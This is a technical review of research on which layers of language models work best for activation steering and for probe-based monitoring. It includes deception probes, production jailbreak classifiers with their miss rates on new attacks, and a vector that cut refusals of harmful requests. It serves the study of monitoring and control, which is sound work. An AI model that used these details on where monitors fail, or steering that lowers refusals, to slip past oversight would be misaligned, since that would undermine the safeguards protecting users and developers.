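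| Concept | Best layer for reading | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For high stakes and sycophancy, steering worked best nine or ten layers before the best layer for reading, and well before the band that Wang and colleagues recommend. The scoring method probably contributed. Bajwa and Poesio steered only a transcript's tokens, then asked the model whether the behaviour was present and compared the probabilities of "YES" and "NO". Attention has to carry the effect from the transcript to the final token, which favours steering at early layers. Similarly, in the vision-language models, patching the changed word stopped working once the evidence had reached the final token.

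When Bajwa and Poesio instead let the model write replies and had another model judge them, the two measures often disagreed. On arithmetic questions, one setting of the sycophancy direction made the model less likely to answer that a transcript was sycophantic. The same setting raised the judge's sycophancy score for the model's own replies from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10, although the replies also became much less coherent. The same vector can appear to reduce or increase a behaviour depending on what the experimenter scores.

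Steering a property of the whole reply sometimes works best in late layers rather than middle ones. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) changed the language of models' replies. In the 24-layer Qwen 3.5 2B, switching from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23. Steering at layer 18 made 99% of the characters Chinese, compared with 3% for a push of the same size in a random direction. Switching from Chinese to English worked over a much wider range of layers. Language affects every token directly, so late layers may suit it for the same reason they suit a single factual answer.

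### Vectors that steer where the logit lens finds nothing

Task vectors are the clearest exception to Billa's three regimes. They make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without any examples in the prompt. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed them as the difference in means between prompts with and without worked examples. The study covered 12 tasks in each of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

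Nadaf counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%, and the logit lens as successful if, at some layer of the unsteered model, it ranked the correct token among the top ten for more than 10% of prompts. Both succeeded in 58 combinations, only steering in ten, only the logit lens in three, and neither in one. For country capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vector at layer 4 produced up to 88% correct answers, while the logit lens never exceeded 5.6%.

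Some of this gap is expected. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual prediction, so a low score there means the unsteered model was unlikely to give the answer next. Nadaf's stronger evidence is that the score for capitals stayed below 8% even after steering. But the two measurements used different standards. A steered answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the logit lens score covered only the next token. If the steered model wrote "the city of Paris", the answer would count as correct but could still have a low logit lens score.

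A nonlinear probe, checked against one trained on shuffled labels, recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations. None of the methods Nadaf tried found it in the other five.

Even where both methods worked, they worked at different depths. For forming the past tense in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering worked best at about layer 14 on average, but the logit lens could not decode the answer until layer 24. Adding the steering vector at the layer with the highest logit-lens score would therefore be far too late.

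Billa and Nadaf both scored short answers, so scoring alone cannot explain why Billa found late layers best and Nadaf early ones. Billa's direction pushes every prompt towards the same answer, whereas a task vector for capitals has to produce Paris for France and Rome for Italy. The task vector therefore cannot contain the answer, and later layers still have to look it up. Consistent with this, applying the unembedding to the task vectors gave mostly meaningless tokens, with correct answers making up less than 4% of the top 50 on average. Liu's fixed vectors for correct medical answers faced a similar problem, but failed.

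## Why middle layers often steer best

Steering a disposition such as refusal, sycophancy or joy usually works best between a third and three quarters of the way through a model's layers. Researchers have offered several explanations, and each predicts a different result if the experimenter changes the vector, its size or the range of layers searched.

### How far the pattern holds

The widest search so far supports the pattern. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, at every layer of four chat models. Each question offered two answers, one of which matched the behaviour, and Raj measured how much steering raised the probability of that answer. A second pass tried more strengths at the nine layers around the best one. The table counts layers from zero:

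| Model | Layers | Best layers for the seven behaviours | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

The multiple-choice format probably favours middle layers. The answer that matches the target behaviour is sometimes option A and sometimes option B, so a steering vector can't work just by raising the score of one letter. It has to act before the model computes which letter fits. The chosen settings carried over unevenly from these questions to free replies, which a language model rated from 0 to 4. Sycophancy averaged 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the average from 1.86 to about 2.08.

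Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found a much looser pattern in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, which studies why steering often has the opposite of the intended effect. They chose a token that would open the desired reply, such as the "I" of "I can't", and estimated how sharply the model's loss on that token curves as the steering vector changes in each direction. A small change along the sharpest directions has a large effect that varies from prompt to prompt.

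Only 1 to 5% of a typical difference in means, measured by squared length, lay along the 15 sharpest directions, but that small part can account for most of the curvature along the vector. Suppose the curvature is 100 along $x$ and 1 along $y$, and the vector is (0.2, 0.98). The $x$ part is 4% of the squared length, but it contributes $100 \times 0.04 = 4$ to the curvature, compared with about 0.96 from the rest. In Qwen2.5 7B, the unmodified vector lowered refusals of harmful requests from 78% to 36–44%, depending on the layer. With the sharp part removed, the vector raised them to 88–98%. A small flaw in the vector can therefore make a layer look bad for steering.

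To compare layers, Azizi and colleagues kept only the part of each vector along the flattest directions. They then counted how often the steered model still gave an unwanted opening token a higher probability than the wanted one. The table gives the layer where this happened least, with the layers they tested in brackets:

| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21 (7, 14, 21) | 16 (8, 16, 24) | 15 (8, 15, 21) |
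| Sycophancy | 14 (10, 14, 16) | 14 (10, 14, 16) | 19 (19, 20, 21) |
| Toxicity | 10 (10, 16, 22) | 20 (10, 12, 20) | 21 (8, 15, 21) |
| Refusal | 20 (10, 16, 20) | 10 (10, 16, 20) | 8 (8, 10, 12) |

The best layer for refusal was 20, 10 or 8, depending on the model. Sentiment peaked later than sycophancy in Qwen and Llama but earlier in Mistral, where the sycophancy test covered only layers 19 to 21. Azizi and colleagues suggest that different concepts separate from surface features at different depths. However, the best layer was the earliest of the three layers tested in four cases, the middle one in four and the latest in four, which is the split expected by chance. Even at layer 20, its best layer for refusal, Qwen still preferred the unwanted token in 71% of the refusal tests.

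*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the range of layers where steering works depends strongly on the concept, so testing every concept at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable. Some concepts are clear exceptions to the middle-layer pattern. Steering worked best near the end of the network for factual answers in Billa's work and language switching in Srivastav's, while Bajwa and Poesio had most success near the beginning with two safety concepts. The middle-layer pattern is therefore a tendency, found mainly in behaviours that affect a whole reply.

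### A formed concept and enough remaining layers

One explanation is that steering needs a layer where the model already represents the concept, so that the vector has a clear meaning, and where enough layers remain to turn the change into different behaviour. This would explain why effects are weak at both ends of the network, and why the layer where a concept is easiest to detect can be too late for steering.

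Wang and colleagues, whose emotion study found such a gap, turned the idea into a formula. With $p_\ell$ as probe accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $L$ as the last layer,

$$\text{steering effect at } \ell \;\propto\; \max(0,\,p_\ell-\theta)\times\max(0,\,L-\ell-\tau).$$

Here $\theta$ is the accuracy a layer must exceed and $\tau$ the number of remaining layers it must exceed. The next table uses invented accuracies for a 12-layer model, with $\theta = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0$:

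| Layer | Probe accuracy | Accuracy above 0.5 | Layers remaining | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 10 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.0 |

Accuracy rises all the way to layer 12, but the product peaks at layer 6. Wang and colleagues searched for the best thresholds separately in each of their three models:

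| Model | $\theta$ | $\tau$ | Predicted best layer | Measured best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The agreement in Qwen and Phi-4 is weak evidence because two adjustable numbers had to match only one layer per model. The thresholds also differ so much between models that values fitted to one would help little in another.

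For MiniCPM, the formula's prediction was nine layers too early, and no other thresholds could have fixed this. Probe accuracy peaks at layer 10. At any later layer, accuracy is no higher and fewer layers remain, so the product can't be larger. The formula therefore can't predict that steering works best after the layer where probe accuracy peaks. Wang and colleagues suggest that each model may also have a minimum depth below which steering fails, but a minimum fitted separately to each model would explain almost any result. MiniCPM's measured peak may be noise, so this failure doesn't prove the formula wrong.

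Zhong and Li's deletion experiment gives some separate evidence that a vector needs several layers to take effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the persona vector four layers after adding it restored far fewer refusals than deleting it after two. The results for Qwen2.5 7B were less regular.

The formula also depends on the number of layers remaining rather than the fraction of the network remaining. An 80-layer model at a relative depth of 0.8 has as many layers left as a 32-layer model at its midpoint, so models with more layers should allow steering at greater relative depths. The refusal layers that Arditi and colleagues selected don't show this pattern, since the selected layer was in the first third of the network for two of their three 80-layer models.

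### Late layers and the choice of token

A related explanation uses the stages proposed by Lad and colleagues, in which early layers assemble words and late layers settle on the next token. Steering too early interferes with how the model processes the text, and steering too late happens after the next token is largely determined. *Steering by Influence* (2026) estimates how much each training example contributes to a concept, and found that these scores were concentrated in the middle layers. It hypothesizes that stronger steering there would disrupt the model less because it avoids the token processing in the early and late layers.

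The best direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' logit-lens analysis of Qwen2.5-Omni, which tracked the rank of the target emotion's token across layers for 30 prompts and three emotions. The median rank stayed around ten thousand through layer 22, then jumped to second or better at layer 23. Steering worked best at about layer 19, before the jump, and had almost no effect in layers 25 to 27, after it. They ran this analysis in only one model.

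The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict weak steering in the last layers. If the number of remaining layters limits steering, the effect should fade gradually as that number shrinks. If the model's choice of token limits it, the effect should drop at the depth where the model makes that choice. This depth can vary between tokens, as Chuang and colleagues found when they compared common words with names and dates.

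A vector added at the last layer still changes every token's score, so "committed" is also too strong a description of the late layers. The change can't adapt to the context, so it helps only if it raises the scores of words that suit many different prompts. A direction for Chinese does this, since almost any Chinese token helps switch the reply to Chinese, but a direction for joy may not. This would explain why Srivastav could switch a model's language so late in the network.

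### Growing hidden states

The hidden state vector usually gets longer from layer to layer. In GPT-2 XL it grows by about 4.5% per layer, so it is four times as long after about 32 layers. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it, so a steering vector's influence depends on its length relative to the hidden state's.

Suppose the hidden state has length 40 at an early layer and 160 at a late one. A steering vector of length 8 is then 20% as long as the hidden state at the early layer but only 5% as long at the late layer, where it would need a length of 32 to reach 20%. Using the same vector length at every layer can therefore make late layers look unresponsive to steering.

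This explanation accounts only for the weaker steering in the last layers, since by the same reasoning a fixed vector should have its strongest effect in the first layers. It also applies less to vectors that keep their natural length, because a difference-in-means vector tends to get longer with depth too, as Zhong and Li's persona vector did.

The vector's size relative to the hidden state does not fully explain why steering peaks in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues' emotion vectors were always 12% as long as the hidden state, and steering still peaked there.

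This scaling favours late layers. In the example above, it gives a vector of length 4.8 at the early layer and 19.2 at the late one. By the time the hidden state has grown to length 160, the early vector is only 3% as long, unless the layers in between have amplified it. So the weak effects in the last layers of Qwen2.5-Omni can't be due to the vectors being too small.

Raj provides a broader but less direct test. Its search for the best layer used vectors with the average natural length for each layer, so their length relative to the hidden state varied. A separate experiment fixed that ratio at 20% and measured how steering one behaviour changed the other six. Averaged over the four models, these side effects were largest at a relative depth of 0.42, where answer probabilities changed by about 0.036, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the six other depths tested. Side effects may not peak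 at the same depth as the intended effect, and Raj tested only depths from 0.25 to 0.75.

The middle peak therefore survives scaling in the two experiments that tried it, so growing hidden states don't explain the pattern on their own.

### Which layers researchers search

The pattern may also come partly from where researchers look. Several studies follow Arditi and colleagues in excluding the last fifth of the layers. Hundia and colleagues searched only layers 10 to 31, which leaves out the last ten of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers. They write that they chose this range because earlier work had found steering weaker outside it, and they cite Arditi and colleagues. But that study excluded late layers in advance, so the layers it selected don't show that steering fails in late ones.

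A study can also test so few layers that the choice of candidates largely determines which one comes out best. For refusal in Mistral 7B, Azizi and colleagues tested only layers 8, 10 and 12 of 32, so they could not have found that the midpoint or a later layer worked best. *Steering by Influence* did not steer the first and last layers.

For whole-reply behaviours, the evidence so far suggests that the choice of which layers to search doesn't explain the whole pattern. If it did, full searches should often find the best layer near the end. Raj's first pass included every layer, but none of the 28 combinations of model and behaviour had its best layer beyond a relative depth of 0.70. Wang and colleagues' full search of Qwen2.5-Omni gave a consistent result. Still, the choice of layers probably makes the pattern look more uniform than it is, and agreement between studies that search the same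 range is weak evidence for it.

### When the model recovers from steering

In all these explanations, the layers after the steered one help the vector take effect or, at worst, are too few to respond to it. Later layers might also undo the change. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a model recovers from steering while the steering continues.

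Researchers asked five models to explain simple topics while using sparse autoencoder features to steer them towards something unrelated. They set the steering strength so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions was active. It wrote about standing and sitting, then stopped with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of replies, compared with less than 1% for the four smaller models. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 replies.

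Limited evidence suggests that the choice of layer affects how often a model recovers from steering. The autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B came from layer 50 of 80, but McKenzie and colleagues steered at layer 33 because that gave better replies and clearer recoveries. In Gemma 2 27B, they also saw more recoveries from steering at layer 22 than at layer 34. They suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers to process the change and perhaps correct it. If so, extra layers can weaken steering as well as strengthen it, and the best layer would have to be late enough to limit the correction.

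McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that choosing layer 33 after seeing the results could bias their findings, and they don't report how often recovery occurred at layer 50. A direction from layer 50 may also mean something different at layer 33. More importantly, a model can recover by reading its own text, without any later layer cancelling the vector. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the start of an off-topic reply, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases. In a matched comparison, the steered model did so in 2 to 3%.

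The preceding text doesn't seem to fully explain what happens after a model corrects itself. The researchers had the model continue steered replies from three starting points and rated the continuations for relevance. The average score was 8.7 with no previous text, 30.4 after an equally long on-topic passage and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The correction may simply have been a better guide than the on-topic passage. Setting 26 features linked to self-correction to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, so internal signals play some part. This doesn't show that layers 34 to 80 undo the steering vector.

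*Stories in Space* found that the effect of steering at a single layer faded within a few layers, which is more direct evidence that a change may not persist through later layers.

### Vectors trained for a particular layer

A difference in means may not be the best vector for changing the output. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train vectors that helped a model solve more maths problems. They froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-Math 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then added and trained one vector at a single layer, repeating this for each layer.

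Adding a vector at a single layer improved accuracy on six maths benchmarks for most layers, and for many it achieved a substantial part of the gain from training the whole model. Even at the last layer, the vector closed more than half the gap between the original and fully trained models in Qwen, though much less in Llama. This is hard to reconcile with strict versions of the two explanations based on depth, because by the last layer the choice of token should be nearly complete and no layers remain to act on the vector.

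In Qwen, the last-layer vector mainly raised the probability that the reply would begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, with no steering, produced about three quarters of the vector's accuracy gain. The vector at the layer before also promoted words such as "calculations", and much of its effect came from the final MLP. So the same improvement in accuracy can come from different mechanisms, and some of them may not be useful for safety, since a vector can make a model start its replies with "I" more often without making it more careful.

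Sinii and colleagues also found that the change an early vector caused at a later layer was nearly at right angles to the vector trained there, so early vectors do not simply turn into later ones as they pass through the network. By the end of the network, however, the changes caused by vectors from all layers except the last had become similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The last-layer vector's similarity to the others was only about 0.21.

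*Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which trains vectors to imitate the effect of a prompt, found a similar difference between training setups. A vector trained for one layer alone was nearly at right angles to the vector trained for that layer as part of a set covering all layers. The vector trained alone has to produce the whole effect, which the vectors in a set can produce together.

These results suggest another reason for the middle peak. In the middle layers, the difference between two sets of hidden states may happen to change behaviour well, while late layers need a vector designed to do so. Sinii and colleagues trained only for maths, where a better opening to the answer can help a great deal, so someone would have to repeat the experiment with refusal or sycophancy to test this explanation.

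### An experiment to separate the explanations

One experiment could test all these explanations by steering a single behaviour, such as sycophancy, at every layer of one model, including the last fifth. At each layer, it would use both a difference-in-means vector and a vector trained for that layer. It would match their strengths by how much they change predictions on unrelated text, as Raj did to match random vectors to real ones. It would also fix the first few words of each reply and score only the rest, so that a change in the opening word wouldn't count as success.

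The most informative experiment would add the steering vector at one layer and remove it at a later one. For example, the experimenter could steer at layer 12, then delete whatever remained of the vector at layer 13, 14, 16 or 20. This would vary how many layers can respond to the vector while keeping the steered layer the same, which an ordinary search over layers cannot do. Using prompts for which the model settles on its next token at different layers would separate the effect of the number of remaining layers from the effect of the choice of token.

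| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| A vector needs enough remaining layers | The effect grows with the number of layers before removal, however early or late the token settles |
| Late layers have chosen the token | The effect drops at the depth where the token settles, and the drop moves when that depth changes |
| Hidden states outgrow the vector | The middle peak disappears once the vectors have matched strengths |
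| Researchers search mainly the middle | The last fifth works as well as the middle |
| Later layers undo the change | The effect weakens when the vector stays in place for more layers |
| A difference in means suits only the middle | Trained vectors work at late layers where the difference in means fails |

More than one of these results could occur in the same model. For example, steering might need about five layers to take effect and start to weaken after twenty. The best layer to steer would then be near the middle of a 32-layer model but much later in an 80-layer model.

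## Choosing layers for monitoring and for steering

Until someone runs that experiment, developers have to choose layers by testing them, and monitoring and steering need different tests. A monitor only reads hidden states, so it needs a layer where a probe stays accurate on inputs unlike its training data. Steering needs a layer where it can change the target behaviour substantially with little effect on the model's other abilities.

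### Layers that existing monitors read

| Probe detects | Model | Layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Llama 3.3 70B | 22 of 80 (0.28) |
| High-stakes conversations | a 70B model | 31 of 80 (0.39) |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | one from the middle |
| Jailbreaks related to weapons | Claude Sonnet 4 | all |

The first two are research probes from 2025, and Bajwa and Poesio report the layer each one uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the deception probe at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The high-stakes probe, by McKenzie and colleagues, flags conversations in which bad advice could do serious harm. Both teams compared trained probes to choose a layer, and both chose one before the model's midpoint.

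The other two probes come from companies that monitor real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work that informed the misuse probes Google has deployed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's researchers compared linear probes trained on different numbers of layers. Each probe's input was the hidden states from its layers, joined into one long vector. The test set had about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people whose work did not appear in the training data. With a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe on all layers missed about 1.4% of attacks. Probes on fewer layers did consistently worse. A developer can avoid choosing layers by using all of them, although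 the comparison doesn't show which layers supply the extra information.

Reading every layer costs little once the probe is running, because the model has already computed the hidden states. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the probe needs one multiplication and one addition per number:

$$2 \times 46 \times 4096 \approx 377{,}000$$

operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

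In the full system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that checks every exchange. Testers found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts to break the system.

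Kramár and colleagues wanted to train a monitor that works on inputs of up to a million tokens. Training on such inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the hidden states did not fit in the processors' memory. They used only one layer, and storing every layer would have multiplied the amount of data. A single middle layer is therefore a reasonable compromise when inputs are very long.

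### How a probe combines tokens

A probe scores each token, then combines the scores into one decision. The Gemini study shows that how it combines them can matter a great deal, even at the same layer. The table gives the share of attacks each classifier missed. The weighted error also includes false alarms, giving the most weight to those on ordinary traffic.

| Classifier | Attacks in very long inputs | Known jailbreaks | Newly generated jailbreaks | Weighted error |
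|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

An average over tokens fails on long inputs because irrelevant tokens dilute the harmful ones. If a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, and the input's other 900,000 tokens score zero, the average is about 0.001. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more, but 900,000 small weights can still outweigh 100 large ones. The probe in the third row computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Keeping the highest single-token score instead can cause many false positives. One such probe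 caught all the long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long inputs.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe, which decided the clear cases, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the uncertain 8%. The combination had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide. Every classifier in the table often missed new jailbreaks, and combining the two doesn't solve that problem.

### Testing a monitor's layer on unfamiliar inputs

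Accuracy on familiar inputs is a poor basis for choosing a layer. For deception in Llama 3.1 8B, Bajwa and Poesio found an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. They took layer 12, the earliest with a perfect score. They then tested five probes for each concept on new kinds of input, and the table gives the best result in each case:

| Concept | Layer | Familiar inputs | New inputs |
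|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 0.992 (similar format) |
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 0.706 (role-play) |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.996 | 0.774 (real conversations) |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.976 | 0.879 (arithmetic) |

The deception probes were trained on pairs that differed only in the system prompt, which told the model to be honest or deceptive. They transferred well to a test built the same way, but did much worse on the role-play test, where the scenario stayed the same and the answers differed. The ten layers where the probes were nearly perfect may differ a lot on the role-play test, but Bajwa and Poesio ran it only at layer 12.

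The Apollo probe scored 0.964 on the same role-play test. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that its larger model explains the gap. Size may be only part of the reason. They also cite a test of the high-stakes probe in which using a model with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion raised the score only from 0.887 to 0.916.

A better procedure would compare candidate layers on one unfamiliar dataset and report the best layer's accuracy on another, because the highest of ten scores is partly luck. Developers also need to set the threshold on realistic traffic, since a fixed threshold can fail while the AUROC stays high, as happened in fine-tuned models.

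### The layer sweep in contrastive activation addition

The usual way to choose a steering layer comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used hundreds of questions with two possible answers, one of which showed a behaviour such as sycophancy. At each layer, they computed a steering vector as the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of answer. They added and subtracted this vector at one layer at a time, measured how much the probability of the answer showing the behaviour changed, and chose the layer with the largest effect. They repeated this for seven behaviours and then had a language model rate open-ended replies from 1 to 10.

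Raj turned this sweep into a longer procedure that also limits the damage to other abilities:

1. Divide each behaviour's questions into three sets, for building vectors, choosing settings and final testing. For sycophancy, these had 900, 300 and 300 questions.
2. Build a vector at every layer, and rescale the vectors for different behaviours at a layer to the same length.
3. Steer at every layer with strengths of +1 and −1. Find the layer where the two runs differ most in the average probability of the matching answer.
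4. Take the nine layers centred on that one, and try nine strengths from −2 to 2 at each.
5. Let $\Delta B(\alpha,\ell)$ be the change in that probability at strength $\alpha$ and layer $\ell$. Choose the layer with the highest

$$G(\ell)=\max_{\alpha>0}\Delta B(\alpha,\ell)+\max_{\alpha<0}\big[-\Delta B(\alpha,\ell)\big].$$

6. At that layer, choose the strength with the largest gain that keeps the loss on three ability tests within a fixed budget.
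7. Test the chosen setting on new questions, without further changes.

Step 5 adds a layer's steering effects in both directions. If steering at one layer can raise sycophancy by 0.10 and lower it by 0.20, its total is 0.30. Another layer with 0.18 and 0.16 would rank higher, at 0.34, although it is worse for a developer who only wants less sycophancy. For that developer, the second term alone is the better measure.

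### How much ability steering costs

The three ability tests were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). Raj was cautious about losses. With a budget of 3 points, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy had to be above −3 on every test. The table covers four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions, 56 combinations in all:

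| Permitted loss | Combinations with any usable strength | Of these, passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

To pass, a setting had to change the behaviour in the intended direction and stay within the budget on new ability questions. The behaviour change carried over well, with an average gain of 0.125 on the questions Raj used to choose the settings and 0.124 on new ones. With the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only nine kept their loss of ability within it.

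Some of those failures may be noise. Suppose steering changes whether 3% of 1,500 answers are correct, half for better and half for worse. The average change is zero, but its confidence interval extends about 0.9 points to each side, nearly the whole budget. Raj acknowledges this problem.

The three tests also missed damage elsewhere. With the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points, and perplexity on encyclopedia text rose by 6.6%. The GSM8K figure is imprecise because each setting was tested on only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 combinations. Still, a developer whose model does maths should include a maths test in the budget.

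Raj checked that the gains came from the particular directions and not from disturbing the model in general. Each setting had three kinds of control: 20 random vectors of the same length as the real one, 20 vectors computed from questions with randomly swapped labels, and 20 random vectors scaled to disturb unrelated predictions as much as the real one did. All three kinds had average effects near zero. The swapped-label vectors were the strictest control. The real vector's effect exceeded their 97.5th percentile in 72.5% of settings, and in only 53% for Llama 3.1. One likely reason is that random swaps rarely cancel out exactly, so some of these vectors keep a large part of the real direction, with either sign.

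The procedure chooses the layer before measuring any of the model's abilities, so it can't show whether a neighbouring layer would have changed behaviour nearly as much with less damage to those abilities. Testing abilities at two or three layers would show this with modest extra work.

### Predicting a good steering layer

Sweeps take many runs, especially when a developer wants to steer several layers together. A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, therefore rank layers using only the hidden states from which they build the vectors. A layer's score is

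$$S_\ell = D_\ell + C_\ell,$$

where $D_\ell$ measures how well the two kinds of answer separate and $C_\ell$ how consistently the individual pairs differ in the same direction. A layer can do well on one and badly on the other. If one pair differs by (4, 0) and another by (0, 4), the average is (2, 2), and neither pair points that way.

Several related methods also use separation to choose layers. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) steers every layer whose vector classifies its own training data with an F1 score above 0.7, where F1 combines missed cases and false alarms. *Predictable Steering* (Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues) reports that the separation index $d'$ identifies the best steering layer without a full sweep. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* looks for promising layers in the hidden states at the end of the prompt, but steers with vectors averaged over the reply because those change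 behaviour more. Billa's logit-lens score is an alternative for short factual answers.

These rankings can depend heavily on the wording of the training questions. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) replaced words or characters in those questions while trying to preserve their meaning. When they reran LayerNavigator, its top layer moved by up to 17 positions. It is therefore safer to use such a score to narrow the search and then try steering at the remaining layers.

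Another option is to use several layers instead of one. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* varies the steering strength across layers along a bell-shaped curve. In six of seven models, this worked better than steering a single layer on a benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge. The developer still has to choose the curve's center and width.

### A different layer for each input

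All these methods use the same layers for every prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, asked whether different prompts need different layers. They steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B towards 13 behaviours, using two-answer questions. For each question, they tried seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the log-odds of the answer that matches the behaviour. The slope measures how well steering works, and a question counts as steerable if the slope is positive.

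The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 away in Qwen. Using each question's own best layer would have raised the average slope by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These gains are an upper limit, because finding a question's best layer requires knowing the matching answer.

To make this usable, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the layer from an embedding of the prompt. They tested it with contrastive activation addition, which uses one vector per layer for all prompts, and with Learn to Steer, which computes a new vector for each prompt:

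| Model and vector | Slope, fixed → predicted layer | Steerable questions, fixed → predicted layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, same for all prompts | 1.26 → 1.50 | 75% → 85% |
| Llama 2 7B, computed per prompt | 2.10 → 2.36 | 90% → 92% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B, same for all prompts | 1.49 → 1.68 | 83% → 85% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B, computed per prompt | 1.89 → 2.07 | 88% → 92% |

With a shared vector, predicting the layer raised the slope by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen, far below the upper limit. Adapting the vector to the prompt helped more than adapting the layer. In Llama, it raised the slope from 1.26 to 2.10 with the layer fixed. The predictor also helped when the researchers added text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, so it did not rely only on the exact prompt format.

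Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) extended the idea to several layers at once in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* and tested a simpler explanation for the gains. Their yes-or-no questions were about traits such as conscientiousness. Whether "Yes" or "No" matches the trait depends on the question, so a set of layers may work well for one answer and badly for the other. They therefore built a comparison method that has only two fixed sets of three layers and chooses between them using a classifier that predicts which answer matches the trait.

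The table gives the average rise in the matching answer's probability over six traits, in percentage points. It leaves out questions where the model was already at least 99% sure of that answer:

| How the three layers are chosen | Llama 3 8B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator, same for all questions | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Best fixed set on training questions | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Two fixed sets, by predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
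| Predicted separately for each question | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Best set for each question, using the answers | 32.5 | 21.7 |

Separate predictions beat LayerNavigator by 10 points in Llama and nearly 15 in Aya. But the two fixed sets matched separate predictions in Llama and beat them in Aya, where one good fixed set also did at least as well. Most of the benefit of adapting layers to the question therefore seems to come from knowing which answer to push towards. The Aya averages are less certain because one trait had only eight questions left to test.

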